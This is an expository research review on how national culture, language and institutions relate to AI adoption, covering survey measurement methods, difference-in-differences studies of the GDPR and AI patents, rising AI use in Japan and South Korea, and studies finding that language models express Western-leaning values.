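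Researchers can use a test of measurement invariance to check whether a set of survey questions works the same way in different countries. The test models each answer as a starting level plus the underlying attitude multiplied by a weight. In a hypothetical example, people in countries A and B both have an average trust in AI of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but "trustworthy" sounds stronger in country B's language.

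| Question | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives accurate answers | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 |
| I would follow advice from AI | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 |
| AI is trustworthy | 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.4 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.9 |
| Average answer | 3.5 | 3.3 |

Only the third question makes Country B seem to trust AI less. To detect this, the researcher first checks that the three questions belong together in both countries, then fits a model that forces the weights to be equal in both, and then one that also forces the starting levels to be equal. If a restriction makes the model fit clearly worse, the questions fail that stage.

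Here the weights are equal, so the researcher can compare relationships, such as whether people who trust AI more also use it more. The researcher can compare averages only after dropping the third question or adjusting for its unequal starting levels.

The test can detect one badly translated question but not a general habit of answering cautiously. If that habit lowered country B's answers to all three questions by the same amount, the model would treat the difference as lower trust. The test also requires several questions about the same attitude, so it can't check a result based on a single question, such as Pew's.

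Cvetkovic and colleagues' own results show how hard it can be to interpret differences between countries. In autumn 2024 they surveyed 11,259 people in 12 countries, all of whom had used technology that contains AI. Positive attitudes towards AI and a feeling that technology connects them with others predicted trust in AI in every country, but confidence in their ability to use AI predicted it only in some. Confidence may matter more in those countries, or the questions may have worked differently there. The samples also differed in age, with an average of 37 in South Africa and 52 in Ireland.

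### Personal reluctance or institutions

These results do not support the most direct cultural explanation, that people who dislike uncertainty avoid AI and so lower their country's use of it. Only one of these studies measured individuals' dislike of uncertainty in a large enough sample to be useful. It found no effect, but it left out people who had never tried AI. The evidence that collectivists follow their colleagues more is no stronger.

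The vignette study suggests that culture may instead work through authority, with people in strict societies relying on AI more when their leaders support it. This effect would depend partly on what governments and employers do, which fits the finding that employers' encouragement is closely related to workers' AI use. The same culture could then speed up or slow down adoption, depending on what leaders want.

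To separate personal values from institutions, a survey would have to measure both values and AI use for many people in each of many countries, including people who have never used AI. Researchers could then estimate two effects at once:

AI use = constant + w × (person's value − country's average) + b × country's average

The first effect, w, is measured between people within the same country, and the second, b, between countries. Suppose people rate their dislike of uncertainty from 0 to 10, and that each additional point changes AI use by −1 percentage point for w and −5 for b. A country whose average rating is two points higher would have AI use 10 percentage points lower, but differences between individuals would account for only 2 of those percentage points. The other 8 would come from something that everyone in the country shares, such as its laws, its employers or its income.

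## Studies that follow countries through a change

The studies so far mostly compare countries at a single moment, which makes it hard to separate the effect of culture from those of income, language, laws and other differences. Following the same countries through a change removes much of this problem. South Korea's geography, history and language were the same in 2026 as in 2025, so none of them alone can explain why its AI use rose. But its culture score was also the same, so culture alone can't explain the rise either.

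### Why a fixed score drops out

Researchers often study such changes with a difference-in-differences design. They take countries where something happened, such as a new law (the treated countries), and countries where it did not, and compare how much the outcome changed in each group:

effect = (treated countries after − before) − (comparison countries after − before)

The first subtraction removes anything about a country that stays constant. Comparing the two changes then removes anything that affected every country equally, such as the release of a better chatbot.

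Suppose two of four imaginary countries pass a law that restricts AI. In the first year, the percentage of people using AI in each country is 60 − 0.3 × its uncertainty avoidance score. Without the law, use would rise by 5 percentage points in every country by the second year. The law lowers second-year use by 0.05 percentage points for each point of uncertainty avoidance.

| Country | Uncertainty avoidance | New law | AI use before | AI use after | Change |
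|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | Yes | 36% | 37% | +1 |
| B | 80 | No | 36% | 41% | +5 |
| C | 40 | Yes | 48% | 51% | +3 |
| D | 40 | No | 48% | 53% | +5 |

A and B start 12 points below C and D because of their uncertainty avoidance. That gap is in both years' figures, so it cancels out of the changes. The law's effect is 1 − 5 = −4 points in A and 3 − 5 = −2 points in C. Both estimates would be the same if uncertainty avoidance had lowered AI use twice as much in both years, or not at all.

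The design can therefore measure only how culture changes the effect of something else. It can show that the law had a larger negative effect in A than in C, but not whether uncertainty-avoiding countries use AI less in general.

The result also depends on the parallel-trends assumption that the treated countries would have changed as much as the others had they not been treated. No one can observe this, but researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before the treatment.

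### The EU's data protection law and AI inventors

*Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) applied this design to the GDPR. The law restricts how organisations collect and use personal data, which many AI systems need, so the researchers expected it to discourage AI inventors. Their outcome was the yearly number of AI patents in US records from each of 48 countries from 2000 to 2019, a total of 559,962 patents.

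The treated countries were the EU members, about half of the sample. The comparison countries had weaker privacy laws. The researchers left out Japan, South Korea, Israel, Switzerland, New Zealand and Argentina, whose privacy laws were about as strict as the GDPR. They dated the change to 2011, when the EU revived its plans for reform, because inventors might adapt to a law long before it applies. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and began enforcing it in 2018.

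After 2011, EU countries produced about 10% fewer AI patents than expected from the trend elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues tested whether this loss varied with each of Hofstede's six dimensions. For example, they predicted that individualist inventors would find ways around the obstacles and that uncertainty-avoiding inventors would hold back for fear of penalties. All six results went in the predicted direction and were statistically significant.

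The model uses logarithms, so a coefficient b means a change of e^b − 1. The paper instead reports the coefficients directly as percentages, which is accurate enough for small values but gives an impossible 103% loss of patents for countries at the bottom of the indulgence scale. The correct figure is 64%. The table below uses the correct conversion. Its first column of figures shows how the law's effect changes when a country scores ten points higher, and the other two apply the published coefficients to Denmark's and France's scores.

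| Dimension in the model | Shift for ten more points | Effect of the law, Denmark | Effect of the law, France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | +8% | −12% | −14% |
| Masculinity | +3% | −17% | −10% |
| Indulgence | +17% | +10% | −23% |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −3% | −2% | −19% |
| Power distance | −12% | +31% | −31% |
| Long-term orientation | −12% | +10% | −24% |

A country's estimated loss of AI patents shrinks as its individualism score rises, from about half at a score of 0 to nothing at 90. The loss grows with uncertainty avoidance, from no significant loss at a score of 0 to about 22% at 100.

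Most difference-in-differences studies give each country its own constant in the equation. Yoon and colleagues did not do this in their main model, because the constants would have absorbed the culture scores, which do not change over time. Their model therefore also compares countries with one another. Long-term-oriented countries generally had more AI patents, about 19% more for every ten points, even though the law seemed to reduce their AI patents more. Individualism was not significantly related to the number of AI patents, but the model controlled for each country's earlier AI patents and level of development, which individualism may itself have affected.

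### Whether the comparison was fair

The parallel-trends check supports the main result. From 2003 to 2010, the gap in AI patents between EU members and other countries did not change significantly from year to year, but it did in every year after 2011 except 2012.

But this check covers the EU as a whole, and the cultural results need a stronger assumption. The assumption is that, without the law, the gap between EU and other countries would have changed in the same way at high and low levels of individualism. The euro area's debt crisis, which peaked around 2011, makes this doubtful. It did most damage in countries such as Greece, Portugal and Spain, which are high in uncertainty avoidance and less individualist than northern Europe. The researchers controlled for economic growth and research spending, which should remove some of the crisis's effect but perhaps not all.

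The date of the change is also uncertain. Yoon and colleagues found an effect when they used 2016 or 2018 as the starting year too, but a gap that widened steadily for some other reason would give the same result whichever year they chose. One possible reason is deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, which began to grow rapidly after 2012 with American and Chinese companies in the lead. The results held when the researchers excluded countries with very large populations or numbers of patents, so that lead is probably not the whole explanation.

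The culture scores may also reflect other national traits. In this sample, individualism had a correlation of 0.63 with being a developed country and 0.54 with research spending. The model controls for both, but it doesn't let the law's effect vary with them. Romania and Portugal are both poorer and less individualist than the Netherlands. If the GDPR did more harm in poorer EU countries because small firms there could not afford legal advice, the difference would appear in the model as an effect of individualism. Letting the law's effect vary with income as well would show whether individualism still mattered.

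The six results are also not independent, because the researchers tested the dimensions one at a time and the dimensions are correlated. The correlation was −0.69 between individualism and power distance, and −0.53 between long-term orientation and indulgence. Each estimate for Denmark is an average for countries with its score on one dimension, so the six need not agree, but they range from a loss of 17% to a gain of 31%. The paper's advice has the same problem. It describes Portugal as an attractive place for AI ventures because it is short-term oriented, and also as a country that should give inventors more support because it is uncertainty-avoiding and collectivist. A model with all six dimensions could in principle separate their effects, but about two dozen EU countries are too few to do so precisely.

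Yoon and colleagues report consistent results with GLOBE's practices scores. This is odd for uncertainty avoidance, because Hofstede's and GLOBE's scales for it tend to rank countries in opposite orders. If a high score on either scale goes with a larger loss, fear of the unknown is unlikely to be the reason.

The evidence that EU countries fell behind in AI patents after 2011 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that culture determined how far behind they fell. The study also measured the invention of AI, not its use.

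### The first national AI strategies

Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues used a related design, an event study, to look for effects of a country's first national AI strategy. Governments adopted their strategies in different years, so the researchers lined countries up by time since adoption. They followed each country for up to three years before and after adoption and compared these countries with ones that had no strategy. The main outcome was the United Nations' index of online government services, which runs from 0 to 1. The estimated effects were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

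In the same paper's snapshot comparison of countries, AI readiness accounted for about 82% of the variation in the online government index, partly because the two share components. But when a country's readiness rose, its online government score did not rise noticeably in the following year. The analysis over time used about 495 yearly observations from 177 countries.

The null results are only weak evidence that strategies achieve nothing. The United Nations publishes its index every two years, and the researchers reused each value for the following year. As a result, many of the yearly changes in their data are zero only because a value was repeated. Three years is also a short time for training programmes or data centres to have an effect, and better government websites are a different outcome from more people using AI.

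One likely bias should have made strategies look more effective than they are. Governments already modernising their services may write a strategy sooner, and their services would then improve faster whether or not the strategy helped.

Some cultural explanations depend on AI strategies having an effect. For example, if collective values raise AI use by leading governments to plan AI centrally, those plans must increase use. The event study did not include culture scores, but a researcher could add them, as Yoon and colleagues did, and test whether strategies have a larger effect where people accept authority. The same approach could test Radu's result for European firms, which suggests that a well-prepared government makes little difference to firms' AI use in uncertainty-avoiding countries. Her data came from a single year, so they can't show whether firms' AI use rose after governments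 became better prepared.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea score 92 and 85 on uncertainty avoidance, so by the usual theory both should be slow to take up AI. According to Microsoft, the share of people using AI rose by 34% in Japan and 43% in South Korea between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. The table compares the two with four other countries, using the starting levels from Microsoft's earlier report.

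| Country | Uncertainty avoidance | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Rise in points | Rise in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 23 | 26.6% | 31.2% | 4.6 | 17% |
| United States | 46 | 26.3% | 31.3% | 5.0 | 19% |
| South Korea | 85 | 25.9% | 37.1% | 11.2 | 43% |
| Poland | 93 | 26.4% | 31.0% | 4.6 | 17% |
| Britain | 35 | 36.4% | 42.2% | 5.8 | 16% |
| Japan | 92 | 16.7% | 22.5% | 5.8 | 34% |

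Growth continued in the second quarter. IT之家 reports that South Korea again had the largest rise in percentage points (3.5) and Japan the largest relative to its starting level (about a tenth). South Korea had the largest rise of any major economy for the third quarter in a row, according to *MS “韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승”* (조, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*.

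South Korea's uncertainty-avoidance score stayed at 85 while its AI use rose from 26% to 37% in less than a year, so the score can't by itself explain the rise. High uncertainty avoidance didn't prevent the rise either. The first four countries in the table all started at about 26%, and South Korea, one of the two most uncertainty-avoiding, pulled ahead. A researcher comparing culture scores with AI use would have found South Korea's use slightly behind Denmark's in early 2025 and well ahead a year later.

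Culture could still affect the level of AI use. Japan's use grew quickly but remained low for such a rich country, and caution could have kept it low without preventing fast growth. But South Korea, which scores almost as high on uncertainty avoidance, had a much larger share of users than Japan even before the surge, so something else must account for most of the difference between the two countries.

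Culture might also influence how much AI use rises when models improve. Perhaps cautious people wait until a product is reliable and then take it up quickly. Better models would then raise AI use most in uncertainty-avoiding countries. Poland does not fit this idea, since its use rose no faster than Denmark's. The 25 countries that Microsoft ranks highest for AI use do not fit it either. Among the 23 of them that have a culture score, the correlation between uncertainty avoidance and the percentage-point rise in use is only 0.18, and it is −0.03 if South Korea is left out.

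### Whether better language skills caused the rise

Microsoft attributes a large part of the change to AI models getting better at local languages. On South Korea's university entrance exam, GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, scored 16 out of 100, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. On Japanese professional exams, accuracy rose from about 51% with earlier models to over 90% with recent ones. People would plausibly use a chatbot more once it writes their language well, even if their values stayed the same.

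But Microsoft names two other causes from the same period in South Korea. The government set up a National AI Strategy Committee and moved to expand AI in public services and education. ChatGPT's new image tool also set off a craze for turning photos into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Comparing South Korea with the United States or Poland shows that South Korea's change was unusual, but cannot separate the effects of three causes that occurred together. Products can also change AI use quickly for reasons unrelated to language. The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) gives the example of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which attracted a surge of users in January 2025 because it was cheap and easy to get.

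The timing fits only partly. Microsoft calls GPT-4o the turning point for Korean speakers and says it was released to all users in April 2025, the same month the image craze began. Both fall within the first half of 2025, the baseline for measuring the rise, so they can explain the later growth only if people took time to respond. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, between the two measurements, but by then most of the improvement in Korean had already happened.

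Models also improved in English. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, scores on a difficult general knowledge test rose from 69% to 87% in Japanese and from 75% to 85% in English, so more than half of the gain in Japanese was a general improvement that English speakers also got. To isolate the effect of language, a researcher would have to compare many countries by how much more the models improved in their main language than in English. Picking two countries where use grew unusually fast and then looking for a reason can't isolate that effect, because almost any country has had some recent change that could be given as the reason.

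Japan and Britain show another difficulty with comparing only two countries, which is that the result can depend on the scale. British users had no language gap to close, yet AI use rose by 5.8 percentage points in both countries. On that measure, Japan gained nothing extra from AI's better Japanese, but its growth in per cent was twice as fast as Britain's, which would leave room for a large effect of language. Because Japan started at less than half of Britain's level, the two countries could not have had parallel trends on both scales, and the data do not show which scale is right.

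## Tests of whose values AI models express

A chatbot that writes fluent Korean may still answer questions about family or religion more like an American than a Korean. Researchers check for this by giving AI models the same values surveys that people answer and seeing which country's respondents each model's answers most resemble. These tests measure the values a model expresses, whether or not it has any of its own.

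### Placing a model among countries

Most of the tests use questions from the World Values Survey. Suppose a model answers two of them on scales from 1 to 10.

| | How important is God in your life? | How justifiable is divorce? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3 | 8 |
| Country A, average | 4 | 7 |
| Country B, average | 9 | 3 |

The distance between the model and a country is:

distance = √((difference on question 1)² + (difference on question 2)²)

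The model is √(1 + 1) = 1.4 from country A and √(36 + 25) = 7.8 from country B, so its answers are much more typical of A. Researchers can include more questions by adding a squared difference for each one under the square root. They can also combine ten answers into two coordinates on Inglehart and Welzel's map and measure the distance there.

An average can hide disagreement. If half of a country's people answer 1 and the other half answer 10, a model that answers 5 will be close to the average but match nobody's answer. Some researchers therefore compare a model's answers with the full spread of people's answers.

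*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024) used the map to compare five OpenAI models with people in 107 countries and territories. The researchers told each model, in English, to answer as an average human being. The models most resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. On the map, GPT-4o was a distance of 0.20 from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

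The researchers then told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. GPT-4o's average distance from the country in question fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its answers moved closer to those of 71% of countries. Its distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose to 2.43, which suggests that its original match with Finland did not come from detailed information about Finns.

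### Newer and Chinese models

Chinese models share this lean, which suggests that it does not come only from American companies. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on a moral values questionnaire and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce are justifiable. On both, every model that could be scored answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the 19 questions, the models' similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Like the American respondents, the models were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment.

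The moral questionnaire distinguishes nationalities less reliably. The average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. But every model's answers were closer to the Americans' by a much larger margin, so this explains only part of the result.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map test on 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four from China. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten were on the self-expression side, which favours tolerance and personal choice, but four of the ten were on the traditional side of the other axis, far from Protestant Europe. There is therefore stronger evidence that models lean towards self-expression than that they resemble any one region.

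Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used Hofstede's questionnaire instead. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored closer to the United States than to China, even when they answered in Chinese and took the role of a Chinese person. But Luther and Brown chose the constants in Hofstede's formulas to centre the results from their own tests, so a model's distance from a country depends partly on which other models they tested.

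Most of the evidence shows a Western lean in both American and Chinese models, though not every test finds it. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) also used Hofstede's dimensions but scored models on debate statements. When prompted in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen closely matched Chinese values on every dimension, while DeepSeek did not. The studies used different questions and scales, so they can't show whether the Western lean has shrunk since GPT-4o.

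### Changing the language or naming a country

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give more local answers when users write in their own language. They used 101 survey questions and 13 combinations of language and country, and measured the gap between a model's answer and people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. This table shows how much each type of prompt narrowed the gap, compared with asking in English without naming a country. Negative numbers mean the gap grew.

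| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| The user is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Answer as a person from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Predict how a person from the country would answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Using the local language made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking for a prediction worked best overall, but even for GPT-5.4 and Gemini it closed only about a fifth of the original gap of 0.31 to 0.37. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable because each model gave one answer per question, and people in every country disagree. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, a model that answers yes still has a gap of 0.4, as would a person from that country who answers yes.

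Bulté and Rigouts Terryn reached a similar conclusion about ten models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025). Asking for a particular country's perspective improved the match more than changing the language did, and doing both was no better than naming the country in English. By contrast, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that changing the language could significantly improve the match.

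The language of a prompt can change a model's answer. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models rated a friend's depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when they were given the case in English instead of Chinese. It is doubtful whether such changes reliably bring a model's answers closer to the views of people who speak the language. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared political answers in 16 languages and found that the effect of language varied by topic. It also grouped the languages by the answers they produced, and these groups matched a map of the world's civilisations hardly better than chance. Some of the differences between languages may also come from models' weaker performance in low-resource languages.

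### Unstable answers and refusals

Rewording a survey question can change a person's answer, and it can change a model's a great deal. Nguyen and Ahmad asked the same questions in neutral, friendly and combative tones. The change in tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan in the earlier study. When they reworded the instructions for a question about homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer in 25 of 29 versions. Models can also favour an option because of its place in the list.

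To judge whether such changes matter, Nguyen and Ahmad calculated a ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across rewordings) / spread between models

If a model's answers vary by 0.4 points between runs and by 0.8 between rewordings, while different models' average answers vary by 1 point, the ratio of noise to differences between models is (0.4 + 0.8) / 1 = 1.2. The ratio was above 1, meaning the noise was larger than the differences between models, for 42% of the combinations of model and question that could be scored.

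This is a good reason to distrust a ranking of models by culture. It is a weaker objection to the finding that the models lean the same way, because the ratio compares noise with differences between models, not between countries. If all models gave nearly the same Western answers, the noise would be divided by a very small difference, and the ratio could be high even though the lean was real.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, questioned two further assumptions behind these tests: that a model which agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. They concluded that survey-based tests need systematic checks of both assumptions and of stability.

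Refusals also distort the results. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Meta's Llama 3.1 refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model developed for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the one about national pride. Questions like these distinguish countries especially well, so leaving out the questions, or the models that refuse them, can change which countries the models seem to resemble.

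### Advice and everyday norms

Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a values survey, so researchers have begun to test models in situations closer to normal use. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire and then 1,440 dilemmas, such as whether a government should monitor everyone's data to prevent terrorism. Tradition had a higher priority in the dilemmas than in the questionnaire for all ten models, and conformity had a lower priority for nine. A model's survey answers are therefore a poor guide to how it will weigh values in a particular case. The study did not compare the models with national populations, so it can't show whether their answers to dilemmas are less Western.

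Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, compared AI models' advice with local survey answers. He asked three models for advice on ten personal problems, such as an arranged marriage or a conflict between a career and parents' wishes, for users from ten countries. Other AI models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, and the largest gap was for Nigeria.

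The size of that gap is uncertain, because a score of 3 for advice need not mean the same as a 3 for a survey answer. Jeripity Venkata compared, for example, advice about arranged marriage with people's opinions of divorce.

Japan was the only country for which the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as group-minded. That is possible, but Japan was also the most individualist of the ten countries in his survey data. A model that gave everyone the same moderately individualist advice would seem too individualist for Nigeria and too collectivist for Japan, even if its advice reflected no stereotype of either country.

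Another method tests whether models can estimate local norms accurately. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 situations. Each situation combined a behaviour, such as laughing or flirting, with a setting, and more than 25,000 people had already rated the same situations. The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour, with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33. Using local languages helped modestly, but no model captured the real difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic.

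The researchers also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth, those estimates were second closest. The ratings Americans had actually given were less close, ranking between 4th and 24th closest out of 90.

### When a national average becomes a stereotype

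Telling a model the user's country can correct a Western default, but the advice may then rest on an assumption that the user shares that country's typical values. In Jeripity Venkata's study, adding a sentence such as "I am from India" made all three models' advice more collectivist. Yet values vary so much within countries that advice based on even a perfectly accurate average for India would not suit many Indians.

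The average may also be out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models with over two decades of survey data from 40 countries. When given a country's name, the models generally placed it close to its latest surveyed position on the map, but the position they gave tended to be several years out of date. They also underestimated how far countries had moved and rarely reproduced a change of direction. A test against one year's survey would miss these errors.

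### Where the lean may come from

Models first learn from large amounts of text, and about half of the text on the web is in English, according to an estimate cited by Haslett and colleagues. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* describes a review of more than 1,800 datasets, most of which came from Europe and North America. African and South American creators accounted for less than 0.2%. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models represented the health attitudes of internet users more accurately than those of people offline, which also suggests that the text is a source of the values models express.

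After this first stage, companies train models further on example answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 study which found that models trained on human feedback leaned towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated, high-income Americans. But comparing finished models can't show how much of this leaning came from the people giving feedback and how much from the original text.

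Controlled experiments can separate the two. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the starting models the same and varied the later training data. They chose questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed, and changed the share of answers that matched each group. When the models answered directly, they exaggerated the imbalance. If 70% of the examples matched one group, for instance, a model would side with that group more than 70% of the time. Letting the models reason before answering reduced the exaggeration. A small majority among the people who write or rate answers could therefore produce a larger lean toward that majority's views in the model.

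The starting model also affects which values the finished model expresses. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models, which score answers during later training, kept biases from the pretraining text, although enough data on people's preferences could narrow the differences between reward models. Both stages of training therefore contribute, but neither experiment measured how much each adds to the Western lean of commercial models.

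Chinese models may have acquired some of their lean from American ones. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained its models on the output of GPT models. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on another model's answers picked up that model's opinions, even when none of the answers were to explicit opinion questions. This finding makes such a transfer plausible but does not show that it happened with Chinese models.

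There is less evidence about the effect of developers' guidelines. Haslett and colleagues suggest that teaching models to be harmless may explain why they give so much weight to caring for others, as the American respondents also did. China's government requires models to reflect "socialist core values", but the Chinese models they tested still answered more like Americans, so this requirement does not seem to have outweighed other influences on those answers. In Jeripity Venkata's study, Claude and GPT-5.4 gave almost equally individualist advice, although different companies wrote their guidelines. The cause could be similar training text, similar raters or guidelines that agree on personal autonomy. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of one model that differ only in their guidelines.

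## Do poor language and cultural fit widen the gap between countries?

For AI built around a few languages and cultures to widen the digital divide, it must suit some users worse, those users must gain less and use AI less as a result, and the gap between countries must then grow. Researchers have tested each of these steps, but usually in separate studies. A model's lean towards Western values doesn't by itself explain why countries use AI at different rates, because the model can still be useful in Lagos or Lahore.

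### How badly AI systems fit some users

The evidence of a poor fit is strongest for language. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* cites tests in which large language models answered questions on average about 45 percentage points less accurately in 16 African languages with little digital text than in English and French. ChatGPT recognised only 10% to 20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak. Finnish and Catalan have far fewer speakers, but models handle them better because much more text in those languages is online.

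Even in a widely written language, AI models can work less well with dialects. Arabic models are trained mostly on formal standard Arabic, while people speak Egyptian, Gulf or other dialects. In one study that the World Bank describes, replacing a single key word in a formal sentence with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94% to about 65%.

Some failures that look cultural have other causes. A British model for identifying likely COVID-19 patients did worse in two Vietnamese hospitals because their patients differed from British ones in demographics and illnesses, so translating the software or changing its values would not have helped.

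### What Indian and American writers gained

A model that suits someone badly may still save them time. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a public figure, one about a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. About half of the participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept them with one key.

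Nearly all the Indian participants said they spoke English, so the experiment mostly tested the model's cultural fit rather than its language ability. The model fit Indian culture poorly. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per text with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
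| Time saved | about 35% | about 30% |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from AI | 53% | 42% |

The Indians saved more time per text than the Americans on average, but the difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval ranged from 85 seconds more to 30 seconds less.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Americans benefited more, because they got more out of each suggestion. The researchers divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions the person accepted, and this score was lower for the Indians. But writing speed includes the words people typed themselves. If two people both write 0.36 words per second, and one accepts three suggestions while the other accepts six, the first scores 0.12 and the second 0.06, even if AI saved them the same amount of time. The Indians' lower score may therefore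 mean only that they accepted more suggestions.

The researchers also found that the Indians altered at least one suggestion in 63.5% of texts, compared with 59.4% for the Americans, and took this as a sign of extra effort. They reported the difference as highly significant, but their calculation treated 100 resamplings of the same data as new observations. With 144 Indian texts and 116 American ones, the 4-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points.

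There is better evidence that AI made the Indians write more like Americans. The researchers trained a simple program to identify an author's country. It was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without AI and 83.5% for texts written with it. For the emails, which didn't mention festivals or foods that could reveal the author's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain this, because AI reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both groups.

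AI moved the Indians' texts 0.22 standard deviations towards unaided American writing, but moved the Americans' texts only 0.12 standard deviations towards unaided Indian writing. The Indians' vocabulary also became as varied as the Americans', whose vocabulary hardly changed. An Indian writing about the festival of Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one who used AI wrote about family gatherings and "joyous celebrations".

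AI also made the texts within each country more alike, so some of the convergence was towards a generic style. It is unclear whether AI changed what people chose to write about. Without AI, 13 of 24 Indians picked an Indian public figure, compared with 16 of 36 with AI, a difference that could easily be chance.

The experiment therefore supports the worry about cultural sameness much more than the worry about unequal benefit. It can't show whether poor cultural fit discourages adoption, because participants did not choose whether to have the tool. But the Indian participants relied on the suggestions more, even though the suggestions suited them less.

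### Use in countries with low-resource languages

The best evidence on uptake comes from another study by Microsoft's researchers, *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025). It combined the company's estimates of AI use in 147 economies with a classification of languages by how much text exists online. High-resource languages include English, Spanish and Japanese, mid-resource languages include Arabic, Hindi and Korean, and the rest, such as Chichewa and Guarani, are low-resource. The researchers used GPT-5 to extract each country's dominant language from the CIA's *World Factbook*, then gave the country that language's class.

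Countries with low-resource languages also tend to be poorer, so the researchers controlled for income per person, access to electricity, access to the internet and the age of the population. They gave more weight to comparison countries that resembled the low-resource ones in these respects. In the usual form of this method, if p is the probability that a country with a given income, infrastructure and age structure has a low-resource language, then:

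weight of a comparison country = p / (1 − p)

A comparison country with a p of 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with a p of 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25. Bolivia would therefore get a much larger weight than Switzerland.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI use in other countries | 17.2% | 21.3% |
| AI use in low-resource language countries | 8.5% | 9.9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 8.7 | 11.4 |
| Gap that remains after the controls | 1.2 | 2.1 |

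Misra and colleagues describe the remaining 2.1 points in 2025 as a shortfall of about 20%, measured against the 10% of people who use AI in these countries. Measured against the 12.1% who would be expected to use it, the shortfall is about 17%. The 2.1 points make up less than a fifth of the raw gap of 11.4 points, and the four conditions the researchers controlled for account for the rest.

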